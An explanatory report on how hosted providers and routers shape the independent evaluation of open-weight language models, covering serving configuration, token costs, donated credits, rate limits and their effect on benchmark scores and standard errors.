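# How hosted inference providers shape the independent evaluation of open-weight models

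## What stands between published weights and a benchmark score?

An open-weight model is an AI model, usually a large language model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Well-known families include DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, all from Chinese companies. "Open" means less here than in "open-source software". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for.

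An independent evaluation is a test of a model by someone other than its developer, such as a university group, a government institute or a firm deciding what to buy. It usually uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers tend to publish their own benchmark scores on release day. Outsiders repeat those tests to check the scores, or run tests the developer left out.

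Outsiders depend on the developer for access to a closed model. Publishing the weights ends that dependence in principle, but someone still has to run the model. That means loading the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), splitting the question into tokens (the short chunks of text that language models read and write), and predicting the answer one token at a time. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill about a terabyte, so the largest models need several linked GPUs. Many evaluators don't have that hardware, so they send their questions over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it.

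### The path of one question

Suppose an evaluator asks an open-weight model a chemistry question with four possible answers and lets it use a calculator. The evaluator controls the question and the scoring, but when a provider hosts the model, the evaluator controls very little of what happens in between.

The path starts in the evaluator's test software, where the evaluator writes the instructions, attaches a description of the calculator, caps the length of the answer and chooses settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The evaluator can see all of this and log it easily, but the software can only request what the provider's interface accepts. One widely used package is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Model Providers* page notes that Inspect does not pass a temperature to Anthropic's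 closed models, because Anthropic's interface now rejects that setting, and that Inspect logs a warning when a user sets one anyway.

The request may then go to a router, a service that passes each request on to one of many providers. The best known router, OpenRouter, by default chooses a provider for each request based on measured price, throughput, latency and reliability, and uses backup providers when the preferred one is unavailable. A benchmark of five hundred questions can therefore be spread over several companies but reported as one average score. The evaluator can prevent this by naming a provider and switching off the backups, which is called pinning. Another default, which is easier to miss, allows OpenRouter to send a request to a provider that does not support one of the requested settings, leaving that setting out. The evaluator can prevent this by asking for only providers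 that support all the requested settings.

The question then reaches the provider, where the evaluator can see much less of what happens. The provider checks the request against its rate limits (caps on how much a user may send in a given time) and may change it before it reaches the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists what providers may do behind a model's advertised name: quantize the model (store its numbers in fewer bits), fine-tune it, watermark its output, add safety layers, transform prompts, change the default settings, or pass requests internally to a related variant. The evaluator receives only a status code and a response, and the two do not always match. Li and colleagues saw providers return the code for success with an empty body, or with an error message inside it. Careless test software would score either one as a wrong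 answer.

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens as input, so a chat template must first join the evaluator's messages into one text. The template marks where each speaker begins and ends, writes the description of the calculator in the layout the model saw in training, and may switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. Developers normally publish a template with the weights, because a model trained on one format can do worse on another, but the provider decides which version to load and whether to edit it. Through an ordinary chat interface, the evaluator never sees the finished text and can only guess from the output that something is missing from it. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes an extreme case. Moustafa, who runs a messaging assistant on open models, sent three small images to every host of the vision model MiniMax M3. Two of the hosts reported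 success but returned answers saying that there was no image. Three images are a tiny test, but it takes only a few to notice that an endpoint isn't processing images.

Next comes the serving engine, the software that actually runs the model. Common ones are vLLM and SGLang. The engine batches many customers' requests together, manages the memory that holds each conversation, and carries out the arithmetic on the weights. At each step this arithmetic gives a raw score $z_i$ for every possible next token $i$, which the engine turns into a probability:

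$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is small, the engine picks the top-scoring token almost every time, and when $T$ is large, it picks less likely tokens more often. The engine draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again. If the evaluator's temperature doesn't reach the engine, the engine uses the provider's default, and the published score reflects a temperature that nobody chose for the test. The provider also picks the engine, its version and the precision of the weights, and doesn't always disclose the precision. In September 2026, Moustafa charted 27 endpoints for one DeepSeek model by precision, and ten of them, including DeepSeek's own, had a declared precision of "unknown".

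The engine outputs the model's reasoning, its request to use the calculator and its final answer as one stream of text. A parser splits the stream into labelled fields and turns the calculator request into a tool call, which is structured output that other software can act on. Serving engines come with parsers for the common models, and providers also write their own. When a parser makes a mistake, the model appears to be at fault. Moustafa regularly received tool calls as plain text in the reply, and also responses with everything in the reasoning field and an empty answer field. In the chemistry example, the calculator would never run, or the correct letter would arrive in a field that no one reads. An evaluator who keeps the raw responses can catch some of these errors but can't recover text that the parser discarded.

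The evaluator runs the scorer, which looks for a letter from A to D in the model's response, compares it with the answer key and records a one or a zero. The evaluator can inspect all of the scorer's code, but can't tell from a zero alone which step produced it.

### Four ways to reach a model

How much an evaluator controls between the published weights and the score depends on how they access the model. UK AISI sorts Inspect's built-in connections into groups that roughly match the practical choices. First-party APIs are the developers' own services, such as those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the company behind Kimi). Outside companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, along with the big cloud platforms, host models that others have built. Local options such as vLLM and SGLang are for self-hosting, where the evaluator runs the downloaded weights on hardware they own or rent. Inspect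 can also reach models through OpenRouter.

| Route | Who sets the template, engine, precision and parser | What the evaluator controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-party API | The developer | The question, and the settings that the API accepts |
| Third-party provider | The provider | The same, plus the choice of company |
| Router | Whichever provider receives the request | The same, plus the rules for choosing a provider |
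| Self-hosting | The evaluator | All of it, including the mistakes |

The first-party API is a natural reference point, since the developer presumably knows how its own model should run. It is also the least independent route, because the developer runs the service being tested and outsiders cannot see whether it uses exactly the published weights. Self-hosting removes that doubt but requires a fair amount of engineering. An evaluator who loads an outdated template gets a wrong score, just as a provider would, but can find the error and publish the configuration for others to check.

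The hosted routes are also becoming harder to tell apart. In November 2026, Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* that Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open weights, was replacing its own router for hosted models with OpenRouter's. Unless the user adds a provider's name to the model's name, OpenRouter now chooses the provider for each language-model request made through Hugging Face and tries another if the first fails. Inspect lists Hugging Face's service among its hosted options, so an evaluator who chose it last year is now using a different router even if their code hasn't changed.

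### The size of the market

OpenRouter publishes the most detailed figures. Its *State of AI, 2026* reports that the number of providers on the platform rose from 78 to 131 over the year to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025, 73% in the week of November 9, 2026, and 78% two weeks later, when the platform processed 250 trillion tokens in all. However, closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of customer spending there.

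Counts of the providers on OpenRouter vary. OpenRouter's front page gave "80+" in early September, and Hugging Face used the same figure in November. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a dashboard from a cloud-cost tracking company, listed 103 providers on August 26, of which 82 had any observed usage. The lower figure may therefore count only active providers and the higher one all listed providers, though OpenRouter does not say. All these totals include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly serve their own closed models. The choice for a single popular model is narrower but still wide. Moustafa puts the number of companies serving DeepSeek V4 Flash at about twenty.

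The token shares describe only OpenRouter's customers. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models took 56% of tokens on a second router, Vercel's AI Gateway, in August 2026. Software agents, which resend long histories at every step, account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so a few heavy users can change the shares substantially. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and notes that the large cloud companies do not break their usage down by type of model. None of these sources separates evaluation from other traffic. It still seems clear that hosted access to open-weight models is now a large business with many sellers, and that evaluators are a small group of its customers.

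### The endpoint as the thing under test

OpenRouter counts each combination of a model and a provider as one endpoint. For evaluation that is slightly too coarse, because the same combination can behave differently in March and in June. Li and colleagues offer a fuller definition. They studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a Chinese router with 29 providers, and they define what a customer really uses as a "service object":

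$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

Here $v$ is the label of the model variant, $p$ is the provider, and $\pi$ is the protocol, meaning the request formats that the service accepts. $W$ is the context window (how much text the service can take in at once), $C$ is the price schedule, $L$ is the distribution of speed and delay, $R$ is reliability and how well a client can recover from errors, and $t$ is the time of measurement. Under this definition, a change in any of these makes it a different service, even if its listed name stays the same.

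Their measurements give the definition some support. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own, while speed, context window, accepted formats and error handling differed much more. Several models also became faster between their first and last weeks in the sample. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, a router, which has an interest in the finding that providers differ because it sells the service of choosing among them. They disclose this, and they don't claim that their sample represents the whole market.

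For an evaluator, the definition has a gap because no term in it stands for the quality of the answers, and $v$ is only a label. Li and colleagues say that a name does not prove which checkpoint (which exact set of released weights) is behind an endpoint, and that their data are more informative about cost and speed than about whether two endpoints give equally good answers. A headline such as "DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 80%" is a claim about a checkpoint, but if the test ran on a hosted endpoint, the evidence is about a service that carries the checkpoint's name.

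Providers therefore have two kinds of power over independent evaluation. The first is the power to determine which tests are feasible. Li and colleagues treat this as a filter that comes before any comparison of price or speed. It excludes a provider that lists the model but does not accept the request's format, has too short a context window for the request, or is down. In their tests of 18 providers, an average of 12.2 per model accepted requests in OpenAI's format, and only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. Evaluators would add price and rate limits to the conditions, because they can't run a test that costs more than their grant or would take two months at the permitted speed. Each new provider with a long context window and a low price also makes possible tests that a university department could never have run on its own machines.

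Providers can also alter what a test measures through the template, engine, precision and parser, usually without intending to and often without the evaluator noticing. This can combine with the effect of their prices and usage limits. Evaluators with small budgets will tend to use the cheapest endpoint with the loosest limits, and whatever its operator has done to the model then affects the scores that everyone else reads.

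## Who pays for an independent evaluation, and how much does it cost?

Providers charge by the token. They set one price for input, the text a customer sends, and another for output, the text the model writes. A hosted evaluation therefore costs

$$C = N \times R \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the benchmark and $R$ is the number of repeats (complete runs, which evaluators average to reduce noise). The $t$ terms are the tokens used in one attempt at one item, and the $p$ terms are the prices per token.

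### A question set and an agent benchmark

GPQA Diamond, a common test of scientific knowledge, has 198 multiple-choice questions. A reasoning model might write 20,000 tokens on each, and repeating the test eight times is normal. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) lists June 2026 prices per million input and output tokens for three open-weight models: \$0.88 and \$3.22 for GLM-5, \$0.60 and \$3.07 for Kimi K2.5, and \$0.30 and \$1.20 for MiniMax M2.7. At the average prices of \$0.59 and \$2.50, all eight runs cost about \$79, nearly all of it for output.

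In an agent benchmark the model works through many steps, reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the test software resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds $a$ tokens to the history, a task of $n$ steps sends

$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

input tokens. Suppose a task takes 60 steps and each adds 1,100 tokens, 500 from the model and 600 from its tools. The final history is only 66,000 tokens long, but the evaluator has paid to send about two million.

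| | GPQA Diamond | Agent benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items × repeats | 198 × 8 | 500 × 1 |
| Input tokens per attempt | 300 | 2,000,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Input cost | \$0.28 | \$590 |
| Output cost | \$79 | \$38 |
| Total | \$79 | \$628 |

One repeat of GPQA Diamond costs about \$10. A single pass of the agent benchmark costs roughly sixty times as much, and eight passes would cost about \$5,000.

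Caching can greatly reduce the cost of an agent benchmark. A provider can keep the intermediate results for text it has already processed and charge less when the same text is sent again. *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), from the commercial benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists DeepSeek's April prices for V4 Pro as \$1.74 per million fresh input tokens, \$0.145 per million cached input tokens and \$3.48 per million output tokens. At those prices, the agent benchmark above would cost about \$1,790 without caching and about \$250 if every resent token came from the cache. The cache sits on one provider's machines, so the evaluator loses the discount if a router moves a conversation to another provider partway through.

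### Which price?

A single open-weight model can have many prices. In *Scout Before You Route* (2026), the providers that OpenRouter picked charged from \$0.17 to \$0.60 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The GPQA example would cost between \$5 and \$19 at those rates. The price of DeepSeek V4 Flash also roughly doubled during that study's data collection. List prices can have conditions too. Eight of the fourteen in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) did, such as introductory rates about to expire or a surcharge on requests above 200,000 tokens, which long agent runs can reach.

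Evaluators can save a lot of money by comparing providers. Li and colleagues estimated that sending 1.5 million requests for the model Qwen3-32B to providers chosen by a router cost 37.8% less than the official price. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found a correlation of only +0.05 between price and accuracy among providers of the same model, although the more expensive ones were faster. Paying more is therefore unlikely to improve accuracy, but a cheap endpoint may still be inaccurate.

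Open-weight models are cheaper than closed ones per token, but not always per test. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models on OpenRouter cost six times as much as open ones on average. But some open models generate far more tokens. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B generated 234,000 tokens per run with its reasoning switched on, about ten times as many as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol, and cost \$0.83 compared with Sol's \$0.61. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), the open-weight GLM-5.3 cost 6.1 to 7.6 cents per test episode, compared with 2.9 to 3.7 cents for the closed Claude Sonnet 5.5.

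### What evaluators have spent

Evaluating models on short questions costs almost nothing. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports 16,564 calls to eight models for a total of \$5.35, and presents this as proof that rigorous evaluation doesn't need a large budget. The calls averaged fewer than 600 tokens each, so this holds for short answers but not for long reasoning or agents.

Running a broad battery of tests on an open-weight model can cost more than a thousand dollars. In April 2026, one run of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index cost \$67 for gpt-oss-120b, \$113 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, \$948 for Kimi K2.6 and \$1,071 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with \$4,811 for the closed Claude Opus 4.7. V4 Pro cost fifteen times as much to test as its predecessor V3.2, partly because it wrote 190 million tokens. The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*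 puts the full battery at three cents for V4 Flash, but token prices were the same as in April, so that is almost certainly the cost of one task.

Agent benchmarks with far fewer items can cost as much. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran fourteen models three times each through 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care. The estimated cost per model ranged from \$28 to \$770. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K3 cost \$398, DeepSeek V4 Pro \$202, GLM-5.2 \$173 and MiniMax M3 \$40. The estimates total about \$3,400, and even at that cost the results showed no statistically clear difference between the best model and the next five. The estimates use current prices and leave out failed attempts. For one closed model, Muse Spark 1.2, the estimate was \$127, but the runs actually cost \$185.

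Software tasks cost even more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports run costs from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost \$715 to \$935 for three closed models, and one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost \$641 to \$2,270. The paper proposes stopping an agent once a small classifier can predict whether it will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved about a third of the input tokens and changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 points on average. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that running 32 coding sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 can cost more than \$100, but masks the prices in its sample report. Simulated audits of AI models can cost far more. One set of audit results in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost about \$160,000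 at list prices.

Grading is often done by another model, which can add a second bill. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models to grade 305 recorded sessions of agents using a computer. The cheapest grader cost \$9.53 and the most expensive \$249.60, and average agreement with human labels rose from 71 to 82 on a 100-point scale. A cheaper grader may therefore score the same answers less accurately.

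Published costs are worth checking against the formula. *Risky-Bench* (2026) assumes 100 million input and 50 million output tokens per model and reports a total cost of about \$1,500 for seven models. At the prices it lists, those tokens would cost about \$2,430. Most of the gap comes from two closed models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose listed costs are less than half what the formula gives. Discounts might explain some of the gap, but the cost table mentions none.

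Falling token prices have not made evaluation cheaper overall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined token counts from past benchmark runs with the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. But the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of three to eighteen per year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The overall cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. These estimates cover a single run at the cheapest provider's price, so an evaluator who runs a benchmark eight times at an ordinary price pays far more. The paper's evidence on software tasks is thin, with 21 data points and almost no open-weight models.

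### Larger budgets raise scores as well as bills

Evaluators usually cap the tokens a model may use on each attempt. A low cap saves money but can lower the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six closed models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the cap from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

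The formula gives a rough cost for these gains. An attempt that used the whole extra allowance as fresh input, at \$0.59 per million tokens, would cost \$5.31 more on FrontierMath and \$8.26 more on SWE-Bench Pro. One attempt at each of a hundred SWE-Bench Pro tasks would therefore cost up to \$826 more, for a gain of a third of a point. An evaluator with limited money would do better to spend it on FrontierMath.

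The gains are uncertain. The FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, and the average gain had a spread of ±11.0 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with software feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 without it. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A cheap evaluation with a low budget cap can therefore understate the performance of recent models more than that of older ones.

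### When does renting GPUs cost less?

Self-hosting replaces the price per token with a price per hour. The bill depends first on the model's size: Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, gives the download sizes as 865 GB for V4 Pro and 160 GB for V4 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the hardware behind the firm's reference deployments, the carefully configured copies against which it compares endpoints:

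| Model | Nvidia GPUs |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash | 4 GB200 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3 | 8 B200 |
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 |
| Muse Spark Open | 16 GB200 |

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Artificial Analysis runs it at two bytes per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 1.6 terabytes. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b stores most of its weights in four bits each and would fit on far fewer than eight GPUs, but the extra GPUs let the server answer more questions at once.

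Suppose an evaluator rents $G$ GPUs at $r$ dollars per hour each, and a provider charges $p$ dollars per million output tokens. If input is cheap enough to ignore, renting costs less when the server produces more than

$$q^* = \frac{G\,r}{p}$$

million tokens per hour. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, so take \$4 per GPU-hour as a round number. Eight GPUs then cost \$32 per hour. Against the average hosted price of \$2.50, the server has to produce 12.8 million tokens per hour, or about 3,600 per second. If each answer grows by 50 tokens per second, that means keeping about 71 answers in progress at all times.

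That is achievable for a question set, where the evaluator can send everything at once. With 128 answers in progress, the limit Artificial Analysis set for its copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the GPQA example would take about 1.4 hours and cost \$44 instead of \$79. But the saving covers only about one more hour of server time, which the evaluator can easily use up downloading the weights or fixing a failed launch. Renting a server won't save money on a cheap model. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, at \$0.28 per million output tokens, the hosted test costs about \$9, enough to rent the same server for 17 minutes. A provider can charge so little partly because it fills its GPUs with requests from many customers.

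The case for renting a server is stronger for agent benchmarks, because the evaluator isn't charged each time the agent resends its history. The \$628 spent on the hosted run would rent a server for nearly twenty hours. However, the cached price on V4 Pro is \$250, which would cover fewer than eight hours, and the GPUs sit idle while the agent's tools run. Renting makes most sense for an evaluator who plans many runs of an expensive model and has someone who can keep the server busy.

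Moonshot AI says in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that the full test suite it built to check other companies' copies of its models took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each. That is about 240 GPU-hours, or \$960 at \$4 per GPU-hour, although the H20 is a weaker chip and should rent for less.

Many papers leave hardware out of their reported costs. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) lists its self-hosted models at zero API cost, and *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* counts its local models as having no per-token cost. Both statements are accurate, but they exclude the cost of the GPUs, so a reader who compares them with a hosted model's bill may wrongly conclude that self-hosting is free.

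### The payers

Evaluators or their employers often pay the smaller bills. The experiments in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cost \$2,627 to replicate, which a research group might charge to its department. Companies also pay for evaluations that bear on their own products. Podivilov and several colleagues work for Explyt, which sells a coding assistant and runs AgentLens on it every night. Wang and colleagues work for Nvidia, and their benchmark took more than 5,000 hours of human labelling. These companies fund careful tests that others can use, but the tests cover the tasks the companies care about.

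Academics can also apply for grants and for time on public computing systems. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers have given researchers GPU time on application. Researchers can use this time to host models themselves, but they need cash to pay a hosted provider. A cash grant is a fixed sum, and a provider can raise its price halfway through a project, as happened with V4 Flash. Gundlach and colleagues call the cost of long-context and agent benchmarks "prohibitive" for independent and academic groups, especially those that need to test many models.

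Government institutes can work on a larger scale. The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on 398 tasks with ten attempts at each, or 23,880 attempts, each capped at between 5 and 30 million tokens. Few universities could pay for that. All six models were closed, so the experiment produced no scores for open-weight models. Even a government institute can depend on a developer for access. The institute's cybersecurity data included a model that Anthropic had provided for evaluation.

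Commercial benchmark firms pay for some independent evaluations. In April, Artificial Analysis published the cost of running its tests on seven models. Testing each model once cost about \$7,600 in total, and the firm repeats such tests as new models appear. Gundlach and colleagues argue that high costs led to the rise of such firms. They value the firms' work but complain that it is only partly public. To reconstruct past prices, they had to collect old copies of Artificial Analysis's pages from the Internet Archive.

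### Donated credits

Providers, routers and developers sometimes give evaluators credits, which are prepaid usage of a service. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, used credits from OpenRouter for the tests it ran on that platform when comparing providers of open-weight models. Epoch disclosed this in its post on the comparison and said it had "maintained full editorial control over the output". Even with the credits, it ran each test four times instead of its usual 8 to 32, "for cost reasons".

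Credit programmes also exist for researchers in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have run schemes that outside researchers can apply to, but the credits pay for the donor's own service, so they are of little use for testing open-weight models hosted by other companies. Some subsidies need no application. The *EvalDetectBench* estimates use a standard 50% discount for batch requests, which a provider may answer later. Gundlach and colleagues found models listed at a price of zero, judged that most were promotional offers, and removed them from their data. An evaluator who builds a test around such an offer may not be able to afford to repeat it once the offer ends.

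Whether donated credits change results is largely unknown. No published study seems to compare evaluations run on donated credits with similar ones that the evaluators paid for themselves. The Epoch post offers a little evidence against direct influence, since it lists faults at providers that OpenRouter sells access to and warns that routers can introduce their own bugs. But it is only one case, and a sponsor who dislikes a result can decline to fund the next study without readers knowing.

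Credits can also affect which endpoints a study tests and how well those endpoints perform. They usually work on only one platform, which makes that platform's endpoints cheaper to test than others. A provider that issues credits also knows which account belongs to the evaluator and could give it better service than ordinary customers get. None of these sources reports a provider doing this, but an evaluator can guard against it by repeating part of the test from an ordinary paid account. Disclosing how much the credits were worth, who chose the endpoints and whether the donor saw the results before publication also helps. Epoch named its donor and released its data, but did not give the value of the credits.

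## How do access limits decide which evaluations are run?

Access limits can delay or prevent an evaluation even when the evaluator has the money for it. Rate limits can stretch a test over weeks or months, especially on a free account. Some providers also limit the length of a single answer or conversation, and their terms may forbid the questions needed for a safety test.

### From quotas to days

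Eight repeats of GPQA Diamond take 1,584 requests, and an agent benchmark of 500 tasks at 50 steps each takes 25,000. With the token counts from the cost examples above, GPQA Diamond uses about 32 million tokens and the agent benchmark about 714 million. When a provider caps both requests and tokens, the run takes

$$D = \max\left(\frac{N}{q_r},\ \frac{K}{q_t}\right)$$

days, where $N$ is the number of requests, $K$ is the number of tokens, and $q_r$ and $q_t$ are the daily allowances for each.

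OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists a free plan with 50 requests a day and at least 25 free models. OpenRouter says users who have bought more than \$10 of credits can send the free models 1,000 requests a day. All users are limited to 20 requests a minute on those models, and opening a second account doesn't raise the limit. Groq's *Rate Limits* lists 1,000 requests and 200,000 tokens a day for gpt-oss-120b, but it is unclear whether these limits apply to the free or the paid plan.

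Under its *Rate Limits*, Cerebras allows trial users a million tokens a day, while paying customers get a million uncached tokens a minute on the same model, with no daily cap. Fireworks sets its paid limits by model size. For models with at least 1.6 trillion parameters, customers in the higher spending tiers can reach 648,000 output tokens a minute.

| Access | Cap that decides | GPQA Diamond, 8 repeats | Agent benchmark |
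| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter, free plan | 50 requests a day | 32 days | 500 days |
| OpenRouter, free models after buying credits | 1,000 requests a day | 2 days | 25 days |
| Groq, gpt-oss-120b | 200,000 tokens a day | 161 days | Nearly 10 years |
| Cerebras, trial | 1 million tokens a day | 33 days | 714 days |
| Cerebras, paid | 1 million uncached tokens a minute | 32 minutes | 4 to 12 hours |
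| Fireworks, paid, largest models | 648,000 output tokens a minute | 49 minutes | 20 to 45 minutes |

The ranges depend on how much of the re-sent history comes from the cache. The paid figures also assume that the evaluator runs many requests at once. An agent has to finish one step before it starts the next, so a real run takes at least as long as its slowest task.

Counting only requests can greatly underestimate how long an evaluation takes. Under Groq's request cap alone, GPQA Diamond would take two days, but the token cap extends that to more than five months. The ten-year figure for the agent benchmark is also too low, because Groq also allows only 8,000 tokens a minute. By the eighth step, an agent's history is longer than that, so one request would use more than a minute's allowance.

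Cerebras limits trial users to 30,000 uncached tokens a minute. It estimates each request's tokens in advance, and the estimate includes the maximum answer length that the customer asks for. An evaluator who allows 32,000 tokens per answer would exceed the limit with a single request, so under the published rule Cerebras would refuse every request. The trial also comes with only \$5 of credit, which expires after 30 days.

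Hugging Face limits free users to \$0.10 of credit a month, according to its *Pricing and Billing*. At the average price used earlier, that buys about 40,000 output tokens, or two GPQA questions. All 1,584 attempts would take 66 years on free credit. Users can buy more credit, and Hugging Face adds no markup to the provider's price.

Failed requests make the free quotas smaller still, because OpenRouter counts them. If a quarter of attempts fail, the 32 days become 43.

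Paid quotas rarely prevent a benchmark run, but they can delay it. Fireworks starts customers at a low limit and raises it by 25% at a time, at most every 15 minutes, while they use more than half of it. The limit resets after 72 hours without traffic, so an evaluator who tests one model a month starts at the low limit each time. OpenRouter sets no request cap on paid models, but for some accounts with small balances it reserves the estimated cost of every running request. An evaluator with a few dollars left who sends hundreds of questions at once may have many of them rejected.

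Together AI publishes no fixed quota and says it may restrict access to a model in especially high demand. This could affect evaluators more than most customers, because evaluators most want to test a model just after its release, when demand is likely to be high.

### Fewer questions, fewer repeats, smaller models

Evaluators who run into a quota usually ask fewer questions, repeat them less often or choose a smaller model. The first two make a score less certain by different amounts. With $n$ questions and $R$ repeats, the standard error of the average score is roughly

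$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{R}\right)}$$

$B$ is the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, and $W$ is the variance from the model answering the same question differently each time. For a model that scores 80%, the two add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For example, $B$ might be 0.10 and $W$ 0.06.

| Design | Requests | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 198 questions, 8 repeats | 1,584 | 2.3 points |
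| 198 questions, 1 repeat | 198 | 2.8 points |
| 25 questions, 8 repeats | 200 | 6.6 points |

When an evaluator runs the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond eight times, cutting seven of the runs saves 1,386 requests and adds only half a point to the standard error. Saving the same number of requests by cutting questions nearly triples the standard error. An evaluator with too few requests should therefore keep all the questions and run them fewer times. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models, but its score of 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a standard error of three points, because repeating the benchmark doesn't add questions to it.

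Repeats matter much more when comparing two endpoints that serve the same model. Both answer the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cancel out and only $W$ remains. In the example, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points with one repeat and 0.9 points with eight. A single run is enough to place a model roughly, but it can easily miss a two-point drop in score at one provider.

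Switching to a smaller model because of an access limit changes which model the score describes, but not the standard error. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) planned to test Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, on a free account limited to 250 requests a day. The quota ran out after 13 of 100 calls, so the study tested the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash instead and warned readers not to treat it as Google's flagship. The planned calls were within the daily limit, which suggests that retries or other work had used up the rest of the quota.

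*ACTS* (2026), a benchmark in which models identify ciphers, tested Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Super because OpenRouter offered them and they fit the budget. It calls this choice "explicitly practical rather than representational". This is reasonable for a small study, but if many small studies choose models this way, the models that are cheap and easy to access accumulate far more test results than the rest.

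### When a failed request becomes a wrong answer

Access limits can also distort the score of a test that does go ahead. If a share $e$ of requests fails and the scorer counts each failure as a wrong answer, a model with a true score of $s$ gets a reported score of

$$s' = (1-e)\,s$$

When a quarter of the requests fail, a true score of 80% becomes 60%. A reader would take that for a much weaker model.

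Leaving out the failed questions avoids biasing the score only if the failures are random. Suppose a model gets 95% of the easier half of a benchmark right and 65% of the harder half, for an average of 80%. It writes longer answers to hard questions, so 40% of those requests fail, compared with 10% of the easy ones. Counting the failures as wrong gives a score of 62%, and leaving them out gives 83%.

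*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tests models' knowledge of Australian clinical rules, addresses both risks. It never counts a failed call as a wrong answer. When 67 of the 284 replies from Qwen 3.8 27B came back empty, Epstein also declined to publish a score based on the other 217, because they might not be typical of the whole set. Scoring the empty replies as wrong would have put the model's score nearly a quarter below what it deserved.

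Retries help when failures are independent. If a quarter of requests fail at random, only 0.4% will fail four times in a row. But a request that fails because the evaluator is over a rate limit will probably fail again if the software resends it immediately. Epoch AI allowed three retries in its comparison of providers, but rate limits still caused enough samples to fail that some scores dropped substantially. It counted the remaining errors as failures in that comparison to show how an unreliable provider affects an evaluator's results. For the scores on its public benchmarking site, it resolves all errors except in pathological cases.

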